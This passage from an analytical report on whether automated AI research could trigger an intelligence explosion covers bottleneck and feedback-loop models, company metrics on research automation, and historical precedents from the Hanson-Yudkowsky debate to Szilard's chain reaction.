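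In practice, the world's stock of AI computing power is growing, doubling about every seven months according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI could also help to design better chips and manufacture more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds of about 50 percent that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65 percent for the loop through chip technology and 80 percent for the loop through chip production. These odds are judgements based on qualitative argument. The hardware loops depend on manufacturing and construction, so they could more plausibly drive an acceleration over years than one over months.

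Data is a similar constraint, though it probably affects the breadth of AI's abilities more than the pace of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the results. AI research also offers fairly quick feedback of this kind. Advances in biology may have to wait for real-world evidence, which is slower and more expensive to gather.

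### Tasks that people still have to do

Suppose AI can do 90 percent of AI research, but people still have to do the rest, perhaps because AI has poor judgement about which directions are worth pursuing. Beyond some point, additional AI labour only lengthens the queue for human attention. Tadepalli derives the most research capacity that any amount of AI labour could produce:

maximum capacity = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

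L is human research labour, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do, weighted by the working time they take. Here σ measures how well one research task can replace another, so it differs from the σ that Whitfill and Wu estimated.

With σ at zero, research needs every task in fixed proportions. People leave the automated tasks to AI and concentrate on the remaining tenth, which gets ten times as much human labour as before, so output can rise at most tenfold. With σ at 0.5, abundant work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce work on the others. The exponent becomes 2, and the limit rises to 100 times human capacity. Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61 for σ, taken from an Epoch AI model, and a range from 0 to 0.83.

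| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit at σ = 0 | Limit at σ = 0.5 | Limit at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | About 130,000 times |

Getting close to these limits takes a great deal of AI labour. If 90 percent of tasks are automated and σ is 0.5, AI labour equal to 100 times the human staff raises capacity to about 55 times its original level, and AI labour equal to 1,000 times the human staff raises it to just over 90 times.

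Even so, a large speed-up doesn't require AI to do everything. At λ = 0.8, making progress ten times faster takes an eighteenfold rise in research effort. If AI labour were unlimited, that rise would require automating about 94 percent of tasks at σ = 0, but only about 76 percent at σ = 0.5. If automation stopped there, progress would slow again, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research capacity stayed at its limit.

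The usual reply is that automation wouldn't stop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. In Tadepalli's formula, for example, moving from 90 to 99 percent automation raises the limit tenfold at σ = 0 and a hundredfold at σ = 0.5. On Tadepalli's central figures, each doubling of cumulative research effort divides the human share of the work by about 2.5 and raises the limit about elevenfold.

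In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes the full automation that critics doubt, and part of the growth comes from higher economic output paying for more research, so it doesn't show that software alone could produce an explosion within months. Chan and colleagues add that researchers lack data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate. If AI could never do some 5 percent of the work, the limit would stop rising at 20 times human capacity with σ at zero, or at 400 times with σ at 0.5. A critic who relies on this obstacle has to identify the tasks AI can't do and explain why more work on other tasks can't compensate.

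### The length of each round

Real AI systems improve in rounds, but the growth model's smooth equations ignore how long each round of the feedback loop takes. Ord calls this the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, a date at which capability would become infinite.

Reaching infinity by a fixed date takes infinitely many rounds of improvement before that date, so the generation time, or length of each round, has to shrink quickly towards zero. Halving it each round is fast enough. But if the rounds last one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit and there is no asymptote, however large the improvement in each round. When the rounds do shrink quickly enough, even small improvements lead to an asymptote, provided that their total grows without limit.

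In the smooth model, any r above 1 leads to an asymptote, but no value of r does once each round has a minimum length. The same is true of Ord's version of r, which equals 1 + β(r − 1), where r = λ/β.

Growth without an asymptote can still be very fast. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on. After a year it is about 310 times its starting value, yet it never becomes infinite.

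The length of a round matters more for the top speed. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. At the current pace, software efficiency rises about 1.6-fold in that time. If every improvement had to wait for a new three-month run, tripling the pace would require a fourfold gain per round, which is easier to believe than the roughly hundredfold gain needed for a tenfold pace.

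Developers can avoid part of the delay by improving an existing model repeatedly after its main training run, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability in a shorter run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Ord observes that some feedback loops can take only seconds, such as when an AI agent rewrites its scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools. But he expects such loops to run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same. The delay between rounds is therefore a good reason to doubt the most extreme speeds, but a weaker reason to doubt that progress could become several times faster.

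### Adoption outside the laboratory

The obstacles discussed so far limit what AI can do, while slow adoption mainly limits its effects on the world. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a prominent paper by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread through society slowly, as other important technologies have.

There is good evidence that adoption has been slow so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years. Better AI research may not change this quickly. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics of advanced AI, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth, but automating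 research and development alone might not transform it.

None of this prevents an intelligence explosion, because the feedback loop needs only a few AI companies to adopt their own products. These companies have adopted AI much faster than the executives in the survey, as the steep rise in automated research at Anthropic shows. If a hospital takes ten years to install a new system, that is some evidence of how soon patients will benefit from AI, but almost no evidence of how fast AI research can go.

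Slow adoption of AI could delay the benefits and the defences much more than the dangers. A productivity boom requires thousands of firms to reorganise their work, but one capable attacker is enough for a cyberattack. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and note that organisational procedures can slow the defenders.

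Some things that limit AI's effects can also slow the growth of its capabilities. Disappointing sales could eventually leave AI companies with less money for chips, although investors provide most of that money for now. Politics can affect capabilities more directly. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations reduce the computing power available for experiments, but they would do less to stop an intelligence explosion that ran on chips already installed.

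### Limits that come after the jump

A speed-up that can't go on forever could still go far. That it must end is hardly in dispute, since even Chan and colleagues, who urge governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion, accept it. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, rising difficulty can end a self-amplifying period after it has begun, but how much happens before it ends remains open.

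A variation on Chan and colleagues' example shows how much progress can speed up before it slows. They hold the gap between λ and β at 0.39. Suppose instead that the gap starts at 0.39 and falls by 0.05 with every doubling of software efficiency, so that r soon drops below 1. Progress speeds up for eight doublings, peaks at about 3.3 times its original pace and then slows. Three years of progress would take about 19 months, which is fast but more manageable than the word "explosion" suggests.

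If the gap falls by 0.02 per doubling instead, progress speeds up for 20 doublings and peaks at 16 times its original pace. Seven and a half years of progress take about 23 months, and software becomes a million times as efficient. In both cases, returns diminish and r falls below 1. Historical estimates of r can't be used to distinguish the two cases, because they are averages over past progress and don't show how quickly returns will fall later.

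Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar pattern, which they call a growth spurt. AI may be good at improving some parts of model development and poor at improving others. If the parts it improves account for half the cost, making them free only doubles overall efficiency. If they account for 99 percent, efficiency can rise a hundredfold. Both spurts end when the remaining parts become the bottleneck, but a government would notice only the larger one.

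In Ord's sketch of how a longer explosion might unfold, progress starts at a steady human pace, then accelerates as automation shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can get no shorter, progress continues at a steady but much faster machine pace, and it finally levels off near some ceiling. This account includes real limits on both generation time and ability, but the whole rise takes place before the ceiling on ability matters. Ord also points out that progress wouldn't need to keep accelerating to be dangerous. A constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress at the old rate into every year.

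A ceiling could be close even though nobody has reached it. Ord lists several that could lie well below the physical limits of computation, including the best that neural networks can achieve, gaps in training data and flaws in the AI that starts the process. Nobody knows how much more efficient AI software can become on today's chips. If the limit is ten times today's efficiency, efficiency can double only a little more than three times, and on Chan and colleagues' figures progress would be less than three times its present pace when it reached that limit.

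## Measuring how far AI research is already automated

The growth models describe what would happen once AI does all the research, and no company has reached that point. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in August 2026 AI did none of Anthropic's measured research work without people. It did about a quarter of that work with only light supervision, though whether that is a lot depends on how Anthropic measures the work.

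### What the companies report

Anthropic grades its work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where people don't use AI, to level 5, where the work is fully automated. At level 4, a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while AI does most of the task. This level accounted for 26 percent of the work, up from 1 percent in March. More than 90 percent of the work was at or above the level the scale calls collaboration.

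To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow types. Claude then investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, according to 凤凰网. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise, and the figure is too high if Claude tends to overrate AI's part in the work. The index also doesn't show how much each task contributed to better models.

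Tadepalli's formula for bottlenecks gives a rough estimate of how much 26 percent automation could raise research capacity. With unlimited AI labour on that share and no AI help with the rest, capacity could rise at most 1.35-fold if research needs every task in fixed proportions, or about 2.2-fold at Tadepalli's central value for how well one task can replace another. At 80 percent automation, the same limits would be 5-fold and about 60-fold. Most of the possible gain comes at high levels of automation, so the rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months matters more than the present level.

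OpenAI published its own indicators in September 2026, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. Chan and colleagues cite it, along with two sets of test results, as evidence that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. In 2023 AI could complete only tasks lasting seconds. In July 2026 OpenAI had reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues quote. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so this one must have started at 1 percent or less. The increase suggests that OpenAI's managers think AI labour is worth scarce chips. But the figure measures computing power used, and the resulting research could have grown much less.

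### Code, tests and surveys

Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code that Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Each engineer also merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor when coding is only part of the work. If a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes coding eight times faster, the same work takes 56 percent as long, which makes the researcher about 1.8 times as productive. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's productivity.

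In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated what the eightfold rise in code implies about researchers' productivity. If code and other research work complement each other strongly, researchers shift their time away from coding, so coding must have become at least 23 times faster, and their overall productivity rises 2.75-fold. If code can replace almost any other work, researchers nearly double their coding time and need to produce only 4.2 times as much code per hour to explain the rise. Kwa concludes that a gain above twofold is plausible for individual researchers. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a guess of less than twofold even when AI writes 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. The disagreement is about how much the extra code is worth, which can't be judged from its volume.

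Automatic tests also overstate AI's abilities. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers of real software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. At that rate, a model that passes the tests 80 percent of the time would produce an acceptable change about 40 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but a benchmark score alone wouldn't show it.

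Surveys capture work that tests miss, but they rely on people's impressions. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed threefold. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they had in mind earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

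Experiments that compare work with and without AI would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. In February, METR (2026) called the data from its latest experiment unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so the experiment likely understates how much AI helps.

### How long a task AI can finish

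METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems by measuring the length of tasks in human working time. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. METR first found that it doubled about every seven months (3.3-fold per year). In newer data, covering models from 2024 and 2025, it doubled about every three and a half months (roughly tenfold per year). The horizon would grow from one hour to a working month of 167 hours in a little over four years at the slower rate and a little over two at the faster one.

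A model that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work, so METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, read from the same fitted curve. It is always much shorter, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends it for deciding how much work to hand over without review. Even an 80 percent success rate is low for a long project. If ten tasks must all succeed and each has an 80 percent chance, the project succeeds about one time in nine.

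The tasks behind this measure are also becoming too easy for the best models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the top of the range that METR's tasks can measure. The horizon reported for the best models is therefore closer to a lower bound than a precise estimate. An official who saw it level off could mistake the limits of the test for a slowdown in AI.

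### The 15 percent threshold

The 15 percent that Cunningham and colleagues require, and the 9 percent that they estimate, are gains per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

return to research × gain in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

A model gains 6.5 points when software efficiency grows about 2.7-fold. If the return to research is 1, the threshold is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research as a whole about 15 percent more productive.

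The 9 percent figure that they compare with this threshold is a rough calculation from a survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would be only 4.4 percent per point, while an average of 15 percent would have required a more than ninefold gain.

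Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also point out that human labour is only one input to research, so a gain for engineers overstates the gain for research as a whole. The size of that overstatement is disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take a gain roughly ten times the one it observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about fivefold. METR (2026) also doubts such surveys and, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and wording.

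However, the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and it may understate the current gain because each new model may help more than the last. Suppose productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first 12 points, then to 4 times its original level over the final four. The average gain would still be 9 percent per point, but each of the final four points would have raised productivity by 28 percent, far above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is rising, though nobody has measured how fast.

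The 15 percent threshold isn't fixed either, because it assumes that software efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. The highest software estimate they list is tenfold a year. If that is right and inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7.5 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. Faster growth in research inputs, which OpenAI's 100-fold figure may be a sign of, would push the threshold back up. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is a reasonable central guess, but a minister shouldn't treat the gap between 9 and 15 percent as a safety margin.

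### Whether progress has already sped up

If AI is speeding up research much, models should be improving faster. METR looked for this during its eleven weeks inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate.

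*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives two possible explanations for the drop: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

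METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold on the 1.9 estimate and about 1.3-fold on the 1.4 estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Even at twice the old pace, a year would bring two years of progress, which is far slower than making years of progress in months.

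Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's, though its public wording made it sound lower. The company's public report in August described a substantial speed-up from AI, but one of less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below twofold, although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

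Faster progress doesn't by itself prove that AI is the cause. Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration of about 90 percent on its index to April 2024, well before AI wrote most of the code at these companies. That acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. People can also speed up progress by finding better methods, so the case for a feedback loop depends on evidence about who or what did the research.

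### Software progress against computing power

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

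This matters because outsiders usually estimate software progress by taking the growth in capability and subtracting the part that computing power explains. If they have overestimated computing power, and by more for recent models than for old ones, they have underestimated software progress. The return to research would then be higher than it looks, and the 15 percent threshold would be lower. Kaplan's account also weakens the argument that software gains depend on ever larger training runs.

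It is much weaker evidence that progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers may have needed many experiments to find the algorithms that made training more efficient.

Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that companies use pretraining loss, together with other measures, to set common limits on AI development. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and lower is better. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, gives Kaplan's counterexamples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement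 learning, so a regulator who watched only loss would have missed the ten-point gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet.

### Was there a jump in 2026?

Claude Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a recent discontinuity in AI progress. Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

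Anthropic's general index shows a similar pattern. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a chart that the index rose from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 161 for Mythos Preview two months later. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, an eight-point gain would have taken about six months, so Mythos arrived roughly four months early. This discontinuity is small compared with a jump worth three years of progress, which would have been 47 points.

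The estimated speedup also depends heavily on which model is chosen as the start of the new trend. If it starts at Opus 4.5, growth is 1.86 times as fast as before. If it starts one model later, growth is 4.28 times as fast, because the line then begins just before the jump and is fitted to little else. Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone could support the view that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that view, since they kept rising at the faster pace. A government that sees only public releases would have trouble telling a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration.

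Mathematics is harder to judge. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams recounts was found with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026. Earlier that month, according to The Quantum Insider, a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run. These results show that AI can now do in days what experts had failed to do in years. They don't show a break from trend, because the number of famous problems solved stays near zero until AI is capable enough to solve them, and can then rise quickly even if its ability has grown steadily. Test scores are a better guide to the trend. Scores on a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several benchmarks began rising faster after 2023, and the best fit is a one-off jump with reasoning models followed by growth two to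 three times as fast as before.

The fame of a result is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up AI research. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, based on a proof from an internal Anthropic model. The result overturned two standard assumptions in computer science. For one of the problems, the running time on an input of size n fell from about n^2 to n^1.9992. With a billion items, that saves less than 2 percent, even if the new method has no extra overhead. Proofs are also unusually easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to accelerate first in fields like this, so progress there is likely to outpace research that needs long experiments.

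### What outsiders still need to know

Most of the figures that would reduce the uncertainty either exist only inside the companies or do not exist at all. The table draws mainly on requests made by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Missing figure | What outsiders have now | What it would help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Uncertain estimates | How fast software efficiency is rising |
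| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers | Partial data on staff and experiments, none on running AI | The return to research, and so the 15 percent threshold |
| Progress that extra staff or extra chips would bring | One inconclusive study | Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Shares of tasks and code | How much AI contributes to progress |
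| Capability scores of unreleased models | A few, through METR | The current pace |

Some of this would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. A company could also randomly assign some teams a new model and others the previous one, then compare their research results. That would measure the gain per index point directly, although a one-point difference might be too small to detect.

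Until such data exist, policymakers can decide which measurements to act on. A further rise in the share of code written by AI, say from 80 to 95 percent, should make little difference. Evidence about research judgement should count for more, because choosing research directions is the task critics most expect people to keep. In Anthropic's comparison, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.

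The most worrying combination would be a large share of work at level 5 and progress that keeps accelerating while computing power grows at the same rate. The hypothesis would look weaker if the 26 percent figure stopped rising for a year while models improved, or if the companies used far more AI labour and progress slowed to its old rate.

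## Using earlier technologies as a guide

Outsiders can't yet measure whether automated AI research would sustain itself, so much of the argument about it rests on precedent. An adviser picks a set of past cases, called a reference class, and bases a first estimate for AI on their outcomes. Forecasters call this the outside view, and it works well for some questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, gives an example in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students also said one day before the deadline.

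The students had written many of those essays, which were much alike. AI that takes over AI research has no comparable set of earlier cases, so people choose reference classes that seem to resemble it. Yudkowsky compares three classes that participants in the debate have proposed.

| Reference class | Past cases | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | Prophecies, with an alleged success rate of zero | Nothing much happens |
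| Shifts to a faster mode of economic growth | Farming, industry | The whole economy speeds up enormously |
| Changes in what produces complex designs | The origin of life, the arrival of human designers | A break so large that older trends are little help |

Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis". AI resembles each class in some way, and counting cases can't show which resemblance matters. Deciding that takes a theory of what causes the outcome, so an adviser who quotes a base rate should also state the theory behind it. The class of prophecies is also skewed, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prophecy of human extinction.

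### Past growth against a new mechanism

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this choice on a blog in late 2008. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI that rapidly improves itself.

Hanson relied on the history of growth, which he had set out that year in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. The hunting population doubled about every quarter of a million years, the farming population about every 900 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15. Each mode grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before. If the next shift is similar, Hanson concluded, the world economy will double in somewhere between a week and a month. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 actually gives three weeks and three months.)

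The timing depends even more on which earlier period is used for comparison. Hunting lasted for nine doublings and farming for seven, while industry had already gone through ten, which makes the next shift look overdue. But animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and on that comparison Hanson expected the shift by around 2075.

Hanson thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. A technology that replaced human labour would therefore affect almost everything, whereas even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of manufacturing capital, which was less than 10 percent of American output.

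Hanson, who argued from past trends, was also predicting upheaval, since an economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether a single project could leave everyone else behind. Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10 percent.

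Hanson's main precedent was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because most tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He also expected information to leak between competitors, which would let rivals copy a leader.

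Yudkowsky answered that throughout this history inventions accumulated while the human brain that produced them stayed the same. An AI that redesigned itself would change the inventor too, and he thought the only fair comparison was the origin of life, which nobody could have forecast by extrapolating from the behaviour of stars. In *The Weak Inside View* he applied this to Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. The trend depends on engineers who think at human speed, so it should change if minds running a million times faster replace them. He claimed that progress would speed up but declined to say by how much.

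A reader replied under that essay that computers already did a growing share of chip design, and that this help was needed just to keep the doubling time steady, because each generation of chips was harder to design. The balance between a growing workforce and harder ideas is now measured by r, the returns to research effort. In 2008, precedent could not show which effect was stronger. The estimates of r are poor, but they are more direct evidence on this question than Engelbart or the origin of life.

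A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, scored the predictions that both men had made in passing and found Hanson probably a little ahead, though the result depends on how one weights the topics. This is only weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, because the idea has not yet been tested. Hanson also expected working copies of human brains to arrive before hand-coded AI, but today's leading models are neither, since they learn their abilities from data.

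### How often technologies jump

A larger sample can at least show how often technology breaks from its trend. Several people at the research group AI Impacts assembled one over at least four years, according to the group's *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019). *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the results for 38 trends. Some of the trends came from a public appeal that offered money for examples of abrupt progress. Ideally, contributors would include a series of past measurements, Discover reported.

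For each trend, the researchers extended past progress as a straight line or an exponential curve and compared each new record with that projection. They called a jump large if it equaled more than 100 years of earlier progress. Grace also judged whether the jump was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

Ten events met both conditions:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
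- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War
- the first intercontinental missile
- nuclear weapons
- a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures

Five more events produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years of progress. Another 48 moved a trend ahead by at least ten years, but those trends were too unclear for the jumps to be remarkable.

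Nuclear weapons are the most striking case. Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. If explosives had been doubling in power every 500 years, this jump equalled about 5,600 years of progress. If they had been improving linearly, it equalled about three million years. The size of a discontinuity can therefore depend heavily on how one models the earlier trend, although this one is huge either way. Grace found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, so the size also depends on what is measured.

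The *Great Eastern*, a more awkward case, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump of around 400 years of progress by the usual method. But British warships had been growing along an ever steeper curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. If ships in general were following that curve, the jump was only 11 to 13 years. The curve then failed, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The example is a caution against extrapolating accelerating AI progress towards a vertical line, though it also shows how far a trend can go before it breaks.

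Some sudden jumps in a record came from gradual progress that the record didn't capture. Aircraft became faster and flew further for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did in 1919, its average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. Someone who tracked the range and speed of aircraft could have anticipated the jump. The number of famous problems AI has solved can jump for the same reason.

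On average, each trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 2 percent over twenty years. Grace warns that figures like these are at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the team chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The data are also unreliable in places, but Grace would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

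The 100-year threshold is a bigger problem for a government, because AI could jump ahead by five years of progress, enough to make a new law obsolete, and still fall far short of the threshold. The survey included two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and found no substantial discontinuity in either. Jumps were also most common in product features such as a ship's size, with an average of 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7 for other measures. Grace lists as an open question whether trends jump less when many people are working hard to improve them. If they do, AI progress should be smoother than the trends in the sample.

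An intelligence explosion needs only a lasting change in the rate of progress, though, and Grace found a fairly sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The intensity of the brightest artificial light, for example, had been growing by about half a percent a year. From the 1940s it grew by an average of 90 percent a year for 65 years, which cut the doubling time from about 140 years to 13 months. The survey therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI will make a century's worth of progress overnight, but much weaker reason to doubt a sustained acceleration.

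### The chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

The nuclear chain reaction can show what a sound warning looked like before anyone knew it was sound, although a single case isn't enough to estimate a base rate. The case is useful because the idea's main advocate left a detailed record of the doubts and failures.

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported this under the words "A theory exploded". Rutherford had a good case on the evidence of the day. He was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons, and *Advent calendar #23* (2011) compares using them for power to making antimatter at a particle accelerator and burning it as fuel. According to Invention & Technology's *The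 Atom Bomb Part 1*, he also limited his claim to "the means at present at our disposal". But a biography quotes him as adding that people would probably never control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale, a prediction that no experiment of 1933 could support.

Rutherford may not have believed his own public dismissal of nuclear energy. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release this energy and played the prospect down because he feared a new weapon. If so, an official who trusted the leading expert's public statement would have learned little about what he really thought.

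The physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from Nazi Germany, read about the speech in London. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that as he crossed a street he thought of a process that would avoid Rutherford's problem. Suppose an atom of some element splits when it absorbs one neutron, and releases two. Those two split two more atoms, which release four neutrons, and so on. After 80 doublings, about as many atoms would be splitting at once as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard had identified a mechanism and the exact condition it required, but nobody knew of an element that met that condition.

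For five years the evidence went against Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction. In 1934 he applied for a patent that described the laws of such a reaction, including the critical mass of material it would need. His favourite candidate, beryllium, looked unstable only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He wanted to test every element, at a cost of about £2,000, but the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise the money. Another candidate, indium, also turned out to be stable. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent, so an adviser who gave the idea very little weight that week would have agreed with its inventor.

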